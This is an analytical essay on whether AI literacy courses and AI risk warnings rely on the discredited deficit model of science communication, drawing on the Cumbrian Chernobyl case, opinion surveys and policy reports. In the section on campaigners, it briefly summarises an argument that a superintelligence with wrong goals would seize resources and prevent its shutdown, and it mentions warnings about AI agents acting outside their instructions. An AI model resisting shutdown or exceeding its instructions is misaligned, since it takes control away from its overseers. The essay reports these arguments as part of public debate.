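# The deficit model in AI literacy programmes and AI risk communication

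## What the deficit model is and how to recognise it

The deficit model is the assumption that people hold unwelcome attitudes to a technology because they lack knowledge, and that information will change those attitudes. The term comes from the study of science communication, where researchers mostly use it as a criticism. An official who answers opposition to a nuclear plant with a leaflet on how reactors work follows the model. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) traces its rise to the 1980s, when scientists and governments in Europe and North America feared that a more sceptical public would endanger research funding, and surveys showed that most people knew little textbook science. *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing* (Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá, 2020) recounts that most researchers in the field had rejected the model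 by the early 2000s.

Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the dispute. Universities and companies now run courses in AI literacy, the European Union's AI Act includes a literacy duty, and researchers and campaigners warn the public about the dangers of advanced systems. Critics say both the teaching and the warnings reflect deficit thinking. The deficit model involves more than one belief, and whether the criticism is fair depends on what those beliefs are.

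### Three claims

Someone who reasons by the deficit model makes three claims together:

1. People know little about the technology.
2. Their lack of knowledge explains their attitude to it.
3. Supplying the facts will move their attitude to where experts think it belongs.

A quiz can settle the deficit model's first claim, that people know little about a technology, and for most technologies the scores are low. Low scores do not establish the second claim, that this lack of knowledge causes opposition. If supporters and opponents of nuclear power do equally badly in a physics test, ignorance of physics cannot explain why they disagree.

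The third claim is a prediction, and it can fail even where ignorance did shape the attitude. *Science Communications for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Hudson and Franklin, 2023) cites research on carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food in which people's values affected their reception of the technology more than facts about it did. Once people had formed an opinion, they tended to interpret new facts in a way that confirmed it. The prediction can also come true when the second claim is false. A message may persuade someone whose view never came from ignorance, just as a painkiller can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of painkillers. An experiment in which a leaflet changes minds is therefore weak evidence about why people held their earlier view.

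The third claim also assumes that the experts are right about what the public's attitude should be, but they were wrong in the case study that did most to discredit the model.

### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the British uplands. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne used long interviews with hill farmers in Cumbria, north-west England, to work out why they stopped believing the scientists who advised them.

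Scientists and political leaders said at first that the fallout would have no effects. On 20 June the Minister for Agriculture banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria, with strong assurances that the ban would last about three weeks. After three weeks the government extended it indefinitely, but over a smaller area. Hill farmers sell their lambs in late summer, before the scarce valley grass runs out, so an open-ended ban threatened them with starving flocks. A government scheme let them sell marked, contaminated lambs, but at ruinously low prices. Scientists advised them to wait, saying that contamination levels would soon fall. The levels stayed high, and farmers who took the advice missed the period in which they had to sell to qualify for compensation.

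The forecasts failed because they assumed the wrong soil. Scientists had based them on how caesium behaves in alkaline clay, which binds the element chemically and keeps it out of plants. They expected the lambs to eat contaminated grass once, after which the caesium would wash into the ground and stay there. But the Cumbrian fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so roots kept taking it up and sheep ate it in the new growth. The mistake took about two years to become clear.

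The farmers did not know the chemistry either, but they knew how hill farming works, and the officials' advice repeatedly conflicted with that knowledge. Officials suggested keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley pasture; one farmer said the valley would "be reduced to a desert in days". Another recalled an official who expected contamination levels to drop once the sheep were eating imported feed such as straw, which no farmer there had ever seen a sheep touch. When scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on test plots and fenced sheep in to measure the effect, farmers warned that fell sheep are used to open ground and would lose condition behind a fence. The scientists went ahead but later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason.

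The farmers' distrust also had an older source. Many suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear complex next door, rather than Chernobyl. Scientists responded with an isotope test. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so older material contains relatively more caesium-137. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was roughly ten to one in a typical Sellafield sample and two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout. When Wynne's team asked farmers why they doubted this evidence, many began to talk about a 1957 fire at the same site, then called Windscale, and the secrecy around it. The interviewers at first thought the farmers had changed the subject, but then realised they were explaining why they would not take these institutions' word on a matter they could not check themselves.

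This reasoning was sensible, because a farmer cannot check an isotope ratio but can check advice about straw, and can remember that officials had already been wrong twice, had sounded just as confident then, and had not admitted their mistakes. Close contact with the science did not help. One farmer watched a monitor test several hundred sheep and find 13 or 14 over the limit, then retest those and find only three. Farmers also asked the ministry for measurements taken on the fell tops before 1986. The ministry first sent figures from after the accident, then figures from the coastal lowland.

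The first of the three claims was partly true in this case, because the farmers did lack technical knowledge. The second was false, since their distrust rested on failed forecasts, bad advice and a record of secrecy. The third was also false. The isotope evidence failed to persuade many of them, and the confidence in a quick recovery that officials wanted would have been a mistake. *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (Wearne, 2012), a paper for the board of Britain's Food Standards Agency, reports that the original restrictions covered 9,800 holdings and more than four million sheep, and that eight Cumbrian farms were still restricted almost 26 years later. The last controls ended on 1 June 2012, according to the agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*.

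The farmers' distrust was reasonable, but they were only partly right about the source of the caesium. Only about half of it came from Chernobyl, and the rest came from sources that included weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Some farmers accused the scientists of having known all along, and others accused them of being too arrogant to see their own ignorance. Wynne notes that these accusations cannot both be literally true. The case also covers only one community, with an unusual neighbour. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a later book of similar local studies, called it "hardly surprising" that local people struggled with the science and distrusted experts. Wynne's further point is that the struggle did not cause the distrust.

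Wynne also warns against explaining public doubt by a lack of trust instead of a lack of knowledge, as if officials could supply more trust. Many farmers had relatives or neighbours working at Sellafield, and they voiced doubts in private interviews that they refused to repeat to journalists. Wynne thought an ordinary attitude survey could easily have recorded these farmers as "don't knows".

### Knowledge and attitudes in surveys

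Survey data suggest that ignorance explains little of the variation in people's attitudes to science. Allum and colleagues pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries, covering 1989 to 2004, and estimated how well a person's score on a science quiz predicted their attitude after allowing for age, sex and education. The average standardised coefficient, which can be read much like a correlation, was 0.08, so knowledge accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in attitudes (0.08 squared). For general science knowledge and general attitudes to science, the coefficient was 0.14, or about 2% of the variation. There was practically no relationship between general science knowledge and attitudes to genetically modified food.

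The link between knowledge and attitudes is small but consistent. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries. Older studies used short, fairly crude quizzes, so they probably understate the link. The subject of the quiz also matters, since knowledge of biology predicted attitudes to modified food considerably better than general knowledge did. An earlier paper by Sturgis and Allum argued that knowledge clearly matters to attitudes, but in a more complicated way than the simple deficit model allows.

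One such complication is that the relationship may not be a straight line. Francisco and colleagues reanalysed 84,469 European interviews and found negative attitudes to science most common among people with middling quiz scores. These were also the people who gave most wrong answers where they could have said "don't know", which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. Their model multiplies two curves:

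negative attitude = c(k) × (1 − a(k))

Here k is the share of questions a person gets right, a(k) is the favourable attitude that a straight-line deficit model predicts, and c(k) is confidence, which rises steeply at first and then levels off (roughly −k² + 2k + 0.1). People who know very little have little confidence in any opinion, and people who know a great deal have less to object to, so hostility peaks in between. If that is right, a short course could make its students more hostile. But these surveys and those in the meta-analysis compare different people at one time, so they can't show what happens when one person learns more. They provide evidence on the second claim but leave the third largely untested.

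### From getting the numbers right to making partners

People whose job is to talk about hazards ran into the model's limits in practice. Risk communication means informing people about a hazard, and hearing from them, so that they can decide what to do about it. The second half of that definition took time to arrive. Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, describes seven stages through which the field passed over twenty years, each with its own idea of the one thing needed:

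1. Get the numbers right. Experts work on reducing the risk and see no reason to discuss it. Often nobody asks. If the risk does become an issue, the earlier silence looks suspicious.
2. Tell people the numbers. Analysts hand over their estimates in much the form they produced them, and readers may take the obscurity for concealment.
3. Explain the numbers. Honest explanation includes uncertainty, which an audience used to confident experts can mistake for evasion.
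4. Show people that they have accepted similar risks before. These comparisons leave out benefits. It is quite consistent to accept a large risk for a large benefit and refuse a small one that brings nothing.
5. Show them that it is a good deal. Benefits now come in, but so does the power of wording: a payment looks worse as a "sure loss" than as an "insurance premium".
6. Treat them nicely. Disrespect makes people fear that someone is about to shut them out. Charm without substance makes things worse.
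7. Make them partners. People who live with the risk contribute what they know, early enough to affect the analysis.

Fischhoff calls this history speculative, and it is the recollection of a participant. The most useful item in his list is the last, "all of the above", because it means that later stages build on the earlier ones and do not replace them. People who are treated as partners are still badly informed if the numbers they get are wrong. Fischhoff therefore still thinks facts matter. He and his colleagues developed the mental models approach, in which researchers draw a diagram of how a hazard arises and how people can control it, interview members of the public about how they understand it, and then write messages that fill the gaps and correct the errors. He also describes work by Jon Merz on an operation to clear a neck artery, which showed that only a few of the operation's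 many possible side effects would make any practical difference to a patient's decision. A doctor must make sure the patient understands those few.

All of this assumes that people lack knowledge, but it differs from the deficit model on what the information is for. Fischhoff expects that, ideally, learning about a technology will strengthen people's feelings for or against it, depending on what the technology turns out to be like. He thinks partnership should calm people about minor risks and raise concern where it is warranted. At best, he hopes for "fewer, but better conflicts".

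### AI literacy, and a model that can point either way

The most widely used definition of AI literacy allows for the same distinction. *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) defines it as a set of competencies that enable people to evaluate AI technologies critically, communicate and collaborate effectively with AI, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. The competencies, drawn from a review of 150 documents, include recognising when a product uses AI, judging which problems AI handles well or badly, and imagining how future systems might affect the world, none of which requires programming.

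Long and Magerko plainly make the first claim when they write that public understanding of AI is often limited. They come close to the second when they add that misconceptions can lead to misdirected regulation, which attributes a political outcome to misunderstanding. Their review also started from what AI experts think learners should know, and looked to learners mainly for their perceptions and misconceptions. But their definition of AI literacy does not require students to approve of AI, and someone who learns to evaluate a system critically may well decide against using it.

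Hudson and Franklin are more critical. They argue that efforts to help people use AI have mostly followed the deficit model, with experts sending out simplified facts and ignoring what different users already know and need. They would still supply facts, but would also adapt messages to each audience, give weight to local and professional knowledge, and let the public help set goals for design and policy. In *Your AI Training Is Built on a Model That Failed Forty Years*, Illingworth (2026) compares AI training directly with the Cumbrian case. He describes university working groups in which senior academics decide what staff need to know, package it into workshops and count attendance as success. Illingworth sells his own course in critical AI literacy, and his comparison supports a narrower claim than he makes, because one-way teaching is not in itself the deficit model. A driving lesson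 is mostly one-way, but the instructor does not assume that a pupil's opinion of cars comes from not knowing how to drive. The comparison holds where a course also assumes that people are reluctant to use AI because they do not understand it.

Deficit-model reasoning about AI can point in two directions. A company or ministry that wants people to use AI may read distrust as ignorance of the benefits and expect it to fade with familiarity. A researcher who thinks advanced AI is dangerous may read calm as ignorance of the dangers and expect warnings to change it. Such calm is called complacency, meaning less worry than the speaker thinks the evidence warrants, so the label always depends on the speaker's own estimate of the hazard. Because there are experts on both sides, the same person can be too worried by one expert's standard and not worried enough by another's. Someone can also be concerned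 about what AI will do to society and still use it every day, and a course may change how much they use it without changing their concern.

### Questions to put to a law, course or message

Almost any text that informs people makes the first claim, and there is nothing wrong with that. The questions below are meant to identify the other two claims, in both reassurances and warnings. The last two questions draw on Illingworth's tests for training programmes and on the criteria that, in Wynne's account, the farmers used to judge their experts.

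1. Does it aim at something people will know or be able to do, or at an attitude such as trust, acceptance or alarm?
2. If it blames an attitude on ignorance, what evidence does it give, and has anyone checked whether people who hold the opposite attitude know any more?
3. Would its authors count it a success if people learned everything in it and kept their original view, or moved further from the authors' own?
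4. Can what the audience knows or objects to change anything, whether the content of the course or the decision behind it?
5. Do its authors state their own uncertainties, interests and past mistakes, so that people can judge whether distrust of them is deserved?

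## The view that understanding and use will reduce public distrust of AI

Many people in government and the AI industry see public distrust as an obstacle to the good that AI could do, and expect that distrust to ease as people learn about AI and use it. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) makes this case in detail. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, wrote it with Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute and researchers from the polling company Ipsos.

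The paper draws on an Ipsos survey of 3,727 UK adults conducted in May and June 2025. Ipsos recruits its panel by random postal invitation and gives people without internet access a device and data, so the survey reached people an ordinary online poll would miss.

### The argument from adoption

The argument starts from benefits that depend on public cooperation. AI that can shorten the wait for a medical appointment helps patients only if clinics adopt it and people are willing to use the service. The institute counts benefits lost through slow uptake as a harm caused by distrust. These losses are easy to overlook because a patient who waits an extra nine days never learns that software could have found an earlier slot.

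In the survey, 39% of respondents saw AI mainly as a risk to the UK economy and 20% mainly as an opportunity, while 59% saw it as a risk to national security. Ipsos also asked what stops people from using generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). The most common answer was lack of trust in AI content (38%), followed by privacy (32%) and ethics (28%).

The 38% who gave this answer distrust what AI systems produce, which is narrower than distrusting AI in general. Generative AI can give plausible answers that are false. The Tony Blair Institute calls the scepticism rational, because claims about what AI can do often rest on laboratory performance rather than real-world usefulness. Younger people named the problem more often than older people, although they were more positive about AI overall. Someone can distrust what a chatbot writes, check it and keep using it.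 More accurate systems would address this worry better than a publicity campaign would.

Fairness is also part of the argument. Between 2024 and 2025, confidence in AI skills grew mainly among people on higher incomes. Workers in health, social care and education had little confidence, even though the government expects AI to affect their sectors heavily. This is a good reason to offer training regardless of how people feel about AI, because a care worker who dislikes an AI tool still benefits from knowing how to catch its mistakes.

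The institute cites two earlier technologies as examples of what public opposition can do. Genetically modified crops still have a small market in many countries because of negative public perceptions, despite their potential to reduce hunger and malnutrition. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster of March 2011 and the protests that followed, the German government announced that it would close all the country's nuclear plants by 2022. The institute blames that decision for greater use of fossil fuels, higher electricity prices and slower progress on climate goals. It argues that preventing "Fukushima moments" for AI should be a top priority.

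Both cases support the claim that public opposition can hold back a useful technology. They are weaker evidence that better understanding would have prevented the opposition, because general science knowledge has little to do with attitudes to genetically modified food. The German protests followed a real accident. Similar protests against AI would presumably also follow a real failure, so preventing them is first of all a job for engineers and regulators.

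Ngaire Woods, dean of the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, draws a different lesson from the same two cases in a 2026 column in The Manila Times. By 2020 only 27% of Americans thought genetically modified food was safe, although about 88% of scientists in one survey did. Woods argues that most people cannot evaluate technical evidence themselves, so their trust depends partly on the institutions that develop, sell and regulate a technology. The Cumbrian farmers, for example, could not evaluate the isotope ratios that scientists showed them.

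The institute accepts much of this. Margetts links enthusiasm for AI to trust in public institutions to manage and regulate it (Margetts and Mökander, 2025, *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*). The paper's evidence includes a 30-country survey in which people were more excited about AI where they trusted their government more to regulate it. This is also only a correlation, and countries differ in many other ways.

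### Healthy public attitudes and five recommendations

The institute's stated aim is "healthy public attitudes", by which it means that people understand what AI offers and can benefit from it, know its realistic risks and how to reduce them, and feel able to influence how others develop and deploy it. The institute contrasts this with "uncritical acceptance, automatic rejection or passive disengagement". It says marketing and persuasion will not be enough, because people need good grounds for confidence in both the intentions behind an AI system and its reliability.

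By this definition, someone could understand AI well and still refuse to use it. However, the paper is subtitled "Building Public Trust to Accelerate Adoption", and the paper says government has "a legitimate role in moving public opinion towards beneficial technologies", as in vaccination campaigns. But a vaccination campaign promotes a particular product after trials have shown that it works, whereas "AI" covers uses that people judge very differently. In an earlier Ipsos poll, 66% of people were comfortable with AI analysing traffic data to cut journey times and 10% with AI targeting political messages. The institute therefore advises ministers to talk about specific uses.

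The institute wants public AI projects to publish summaries of how the same service would run without AI, "emphasising both the greater resource requirements and poorer social outcomes". This assumes that the service would be worse without AI, but a fair comparison might find that it worked better.

The five recommendations combine measures that inform people or give them experience of AI with measures that change the systems or their oversight.

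| Recommendation | Information or exposure | Changes to systems or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic communication | Leaders describe benefits people can recognise, such as faster appointments | Little directly, though the institute hopes the messages will help set development goals |
| Real-world evaluation | Departments publish what worked and what failed | Small pilots come before full deployment, and departments improve systems that cause harm or bring no benefit |
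| Responsible governance | Little | Regulators get more money and expertise, and government supports auditing, certification and liability rules |
| Digital upskilling | Workers learn to use AI, check its output and recognise bias | Little, though employers, unions and educators help design the training |
| Public engagement | Open days, broadcast lectures and a national centre "demystify" AI | The centre also offers a platform for participation, but the paper does not explain how visitors' views would affect decisions |

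Three of the five mainly supply information or exposure, but they do not all rely on the deficit model equally. The training is meant to teach skills, and it could succeed while making some people more sceptical. The institute cites research by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which two-thirds of employees admitted relying on AI output without checking it, and a good course should make those employees trust AI less.

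The open days and the centre come closer to the deficit model. Visitors would watch radiologists or traffic controllers use AI in institutions that had already decided to adopt it, and the centre's tasks would include "myth-busting". Jakob Mökander, the institute's director of science and technology policy, wants to show people that AI is "a helpful tool just like any other", as quoted by Margetts and Mökander. An open day that aimed for a healthy attitude to AI would leave visitors free to disagree with that judgement.

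Evaluation and governance are the programme's best defence against the charge of deficit thinking, because they would let bad results and public objections change what government does. Margetts and Mökander put trustworthy systems first and outreach second. The order matters because a government could easily fund the lectures and leave its regulators short of money. The institute thinks the £10 million Britain had set aside to build regulators' capacity was too little.

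### Industry leaders on messaging

In 2026 several industry leaders explained public worry about AI more simply. After the US elections in November, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told the news site Axios, "Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits." TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem* (2026) reports the remark and disputes it, pointing out that millions of people have tried ChatGPT or Google's Gemini and can appreciate the benefits and still be unhappy about AI.

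Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had made a similar complaint on a podcast in August. According to the Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026), he said the field had talked for years about extinction and job losses without properly explaining the benefits or how to reduce the harms. He suggested presenting AI as a source of "more power and personal freedom".

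The following month Altman told Bloomberg Television that the industry's poor explanations had exposed it to a backlash. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI developers have fumbled at communicating the technology's benefits*, adds that local opposition had blocked or delayed 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in a single quarter. But someone who objects to a data centre because of its electricity demand may understand AI well. Constantin also reports that the main constraint in Europe is grid capacity, which better messaging cannot fix. In Denmark, projects waiting for a connection would need about 60 gigawatts, while national peak demand is 7 gigawatts.

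Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, blames false information more than missing information. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports a September interview in which Huang accused people in the industry of "stirring fear across America" with predictions of catastrophe by 2030. Huang called concerns about AI safety legitimate but put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0%. That figure leaves out the uncertainty that Fischhoff considers part of an honest explanation, and Nvidia's sales depend on rapid AI growth.

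All three assume that the public would be calmer if it heard the right things about AI. The institute's comparison of AI users with non-users at first seems to support that assumption.

### Why the gap between users and non-users does not settle the matter

Among the 1,868 respondents in work, 26% of those who used generative AI at work every week saw AI mainly as a risk to society, compared with 56% of those who had not used it in the past year. The institute also ran a regression that held age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity constant, and found that weekly users were 20% more likely to see AI as an opportunity for society.

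The institute calls the relationship "a self-reinforcing spiral", in which trust leads to use and use leads to trust. The survey results would look the same if trust led to use but use did not lead to trust. Among 100 weekly users and 100 non-users who answered as the survey's respondents did, 82 people would see AI mainly as a risk (26 users and 56 non-users) and 118 would not (74 users and 44 non-users). Those numbers could arise without AI use changing anyone's mind, if 32% of the people who already saw AI mainly as a risk (26 of 82) and 63% of the others (74 of 118) had started using it. The others would only need to be about twice as likely to start.

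This is reverse causation: the attitude produces the use. Selection also creates a gap when some other difference between people affects both. Someone who enjoys new gadgets may be more likely to try a chatbot and more hopeful about technology in general. People who try AI, dislike it and give up also drop out of the weekly group, leaving behind those who had a better experience. The general formula is:

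observed gap = effect of use on the users + gap that would exist without any use

The survey measures only the left-hand side, a gap of 30 percentage points. The regression removes the part of the second term due to the characteristics it includes. Two nurses of the same age, sex, ethnicity, education and pay may still have differed in how much they trusted technology companies before either used a chatbot.

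Finding the same correlation in more than one survey does not show that using AI makes people view it more favourably. The institute cites an Alan Turing Institute study in which 68% of children who used generative AI found it exciting, compared with 22% of those who did not, and treats the agreement between studies as a sign that the relationship is robust. It probably is, but children who find a technology exciting are also more likely to try it.

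The institute's paper acknowledges this, calling the relationship "potentially circular" and stating in an appendix that the results should not be treated as evidence of what any policy would cause. Yet it also says the relationship matters "regardless of causality" and uses the gap between users and non-users to argue for open days and a discovery centre. Whether those would work depends on causality. If trust leads to use but not the reverse, open days will mostly attract people who already like AI and will change few minds.

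Trends do not clearly support the spiral either. The institute reports that British concern about AI has grown since 2022–23 while views of its benefits have stayed stable, and it concludes that familiarity does not automatically bring acceptance. In the United States, Pew Research Center polls cited in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* (Tangermann, 2026) show that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. These trends do not refute the spiral, because using AI could reassure users while news about jobs or accidents worries users and non-users alike.

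### An experiment that could test the claim

A randomised trial could separate the effect of using AI from the differences between people who choose to use it and people who do not. Researchers would recruit non-users, record their views and randomly offer half of them an AI tool and training immediately. The other half would get them after the study. Random assignment would make the two groups alike on average, even in unmeasured characteristics. The researchers would then compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who had to wait. They would include people who declined the offer, because those who accepted it may differ from those who did not.

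Suppose that after six months 60% of the first group and 10% of the second use AI every week, and that 50% of the first group and 56% of the second see it mainly as a risk to society. The offer has reduced the share who see AI this way by 6 points. It has also raised weekly use by 50 points, so the estimated reduction among the people it turned into weekly users is 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 points. This calculation assumes that the offer changes attitudes only through use. An enthusiastic trainer could also change attitudes directly, so a third group should get the training without the tool.

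The trial should measure trust in AI output, concern about AI's effects on society and willingness to use AI separately, because they may change in different directions. It should also test whether people can spot the tool's mistakes. The institute wants "justified trust", and researchers could test for this by giving some participants a less reliable tool for tasks where mistakes would do no harm. If trust rose just as much in that group, use would be increasing trust regardless of the tool's reliability.

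Even a successful trial of this kind would leave out many of the people the institute wants to reach. In its paper, the institute distinguishes between people who choose to use an AI tool and people who are subject to decisions that others make with AI, such as benefit claimants and job applicants. Using ChatGPT gives a claimant no control over a system that assesses their claim. To find out what would earn claimants' trust, researchers would have to vary the service itself, for example by adding human review and a quick appeal at randomly chosen benefit offices.

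## The view that the public does not yet grasp the dangers of advanced AI

Many researchers and campaigners who expect AI to cause a catastrophe think the public has heard too little about the danger. Their main fear is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task and that people might be unable to control. Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, by contrast, think the public has heard too much about catastrophe.

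The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on threats to human survival, argued in its 2023 *Paper Summary* that the public knows little about these risks and that it is therefore "imperative" to educate people about them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a longer case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line, adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives nobody reliable control over the system's goals. In their view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to take resources that people need and to stop anyone from switching it off. If it succeeded, its makers would get no second attempt. They therefore want an international agreement to halt the work.

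Many AI researchers think this outcome is much less likely. But the case for telling the public holds even if the danger is uncertain, as long as it is serious enough that the people exposed to it would want to know.

### The argument for raising awareness

The argument for this view starts with warnings from the people who build the technology. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for slower development. Manufacturers who call their own product dangerous are usually more believable because they are speaking against their interest, but a warning about a product's power also advertises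 it. In a Politico poll cited in the article, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought they were marketing.

The public cannot weigh the danger of a superintelligence escaping human control unless people who study the problem describe it to them. Nobody has seen it happen, whereas someone who lives beside a river can watch the water rise.

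The third step is that people tend to project the recent past forward in a straight line, so they badly underestimate anything that grows by doubling. Suppose AI systems could complete one-hour tasks six months ago and can complete two-hour tasks today. Someone who expects another hour every six months will predict eight-hour tasks in three years. If the length doubles every six months instead, AI systems will be able to complete tasks of 2 × 2⁶ = 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. A public that waits for visible danger may therefore have little time left to respond. This step depends on the doubling continuing, which a past trend cannot guarantee.

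Finally, if the public does not take part in decisions about AI, a few companies will settle how much risk everyone else bears. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that company leaders have asked for time so that regulation can catch up, and that President Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Voters can influence that dispute only if they know it exists. One reader who commented on the Observatory's summary said that the political purpose of raising awareness was to widen the range of acceptable policies enough to allow drastic ones.

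### Three meanings of complacency

The word "complacent" could describe people who have never heard that AI could escape human control, people who have heard the argument and find it unconvincing, or people who are convinced but think more about paying the rent. All three groups may look equally calm to a campaigner, but only the first would learn something new from a leaflet describing the danger. The second group needs better evidence, or may be right, and the third may need something useful to do.

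The Observatory's early research seemed to show that most people belonged to the first group. The Observatory asked American and Dutch participants to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. More than 90% did not mention AI, robots or anything similar, according to a reply from the project in the discussion below the summary. The reply suggests that people thought a robot takeover was unlikely or more than a hundred years away. An open question records what comes to mind first, so they may also not have thought of it.

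A direct question produced very different results in the same year. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The two samples differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that many people who would not have raised the subject themselves were worried when a pollster mentioned it.

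### What Americans fear

Most Americans appeared to be worried about AI by autumn 2026. In late September, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

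The burst of warnings in September about AI agents acting outside their instructions probably does not explain the figure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) already gives 63% for a similar question in February. People had evidently noticed how fast AI was developing, although that does not mean they could predict where it would lead.

Chapman University asks Americans every year how much they fear each item on a long list, and ranks the items by the share who are "afraid" or "very afraid". In the 2026 survey, conducted in the spring, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). AI had never been in the top ten before.

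Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, concludes that people fear AI more than a terminal diagnosis for someone they love. The ranking cannot show this because it measures how many people fear each thing, not how strongly they fear it. A woman who is afraid of AI and terrified for her sick father is counted once for each fear.

The rise into the top ten may also be partly due to a change in the questionnaire, because the two AI fears that reached it appear to be new questions. In 2025, the only entry beginning with "Artificial Intelligence" in the alphabetical list, Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), was about AI replacing people at work. That fear ranked 17th, at 49.2%, in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low* (2025).

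The AI fears that Marketplace lists from the 2026 survey concern politics, the economy, the environment, jobs and personal relationships, not extinction. This leaves campaigners with a narrower version of their premise, that the public is worried about AI but mostly about harms other than extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports that version. Asked in September which concerned them more, 52% of Americans chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Being more concerned about human misuse is hardly a sign of ignorance, since people can do great harm with a system that obeys them perfectly.

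### Belief without priority

Even extinction no longer strikes most Americans as far-fetched. The results depend heavily on the wording:

| Poll (2026) | What Americans said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
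| The Argument, May–June | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably say they were concerned and still call it unlikely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes the last poll, which surveyed 3,008 registered voters and set the strictest standard. More than a quarter of voters met it, even though the poll took place before the September warnings.

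None of these polls tested whether people understood how AI might become dangerous. A respondent could be very worried about a robot uprising like those in films and know nothing of the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The polls are evidence that people are not calm about AI, but people may still know little about its dangers.

Complacency in the third sense, giving the danger a low priority, has better support. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two top issues. About 27% thought extinction likely, made up of 25% who did not name AI and 2% who did. AI was therefore a top-two issue for about 7% of those who expected extinction (2 of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 of 73). Rounding makes these last two figures rough, but believing in the danger seems to have done little to make it a political priority.

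Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger remains theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. Opinion could then change quickly, but Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to change it. A less troubling explanation is that voters rank issues partly by whether an election can do anything about them. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and someone who thinks both parties would handle it equally badly has no reason to vote on it, even if they are frightened.

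Salience also depends on how many issues respondents may name. In a second AP-NORC survey in October, 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Voters polled on election day, 3 November, had to choose a single issue. About four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which left roughly three in ten for all other issues.

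AI was nevertheless more prominent in these elections than before, largely because of data centres. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres featured prominently in major races, and Marketplace describes local opposition hardening in both parties. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% of respondents opposed an AI data centre being built where they lived, according to EconoTimes. Residents can object to the location of a planned building and their council can refuse permission, but warnings about superintelligence involve no such site or local decision. Campaigners therefore cannot assume that people who oppose data centres have taken in those warnings.

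### Where the view follows the deficit model

The case for awareness becomes a version of the deficit model when it assumes that facts will produce alarm and that alarm will produce action. The Observatory's measure of success reflects the first assumption. In its research on news articles and videos, the Observatory counted a message as effective if participants afterwards ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction, or gave a higher probability that AI would cause it. This measures agreement with the campaigners, because a participant who watched a video carefully, understood it and lowered their estimate counted as showing no effect on awareness. One reader of the summary raised a related objection, saying they did not want to count success in people with "a new nightmare to stress them out".

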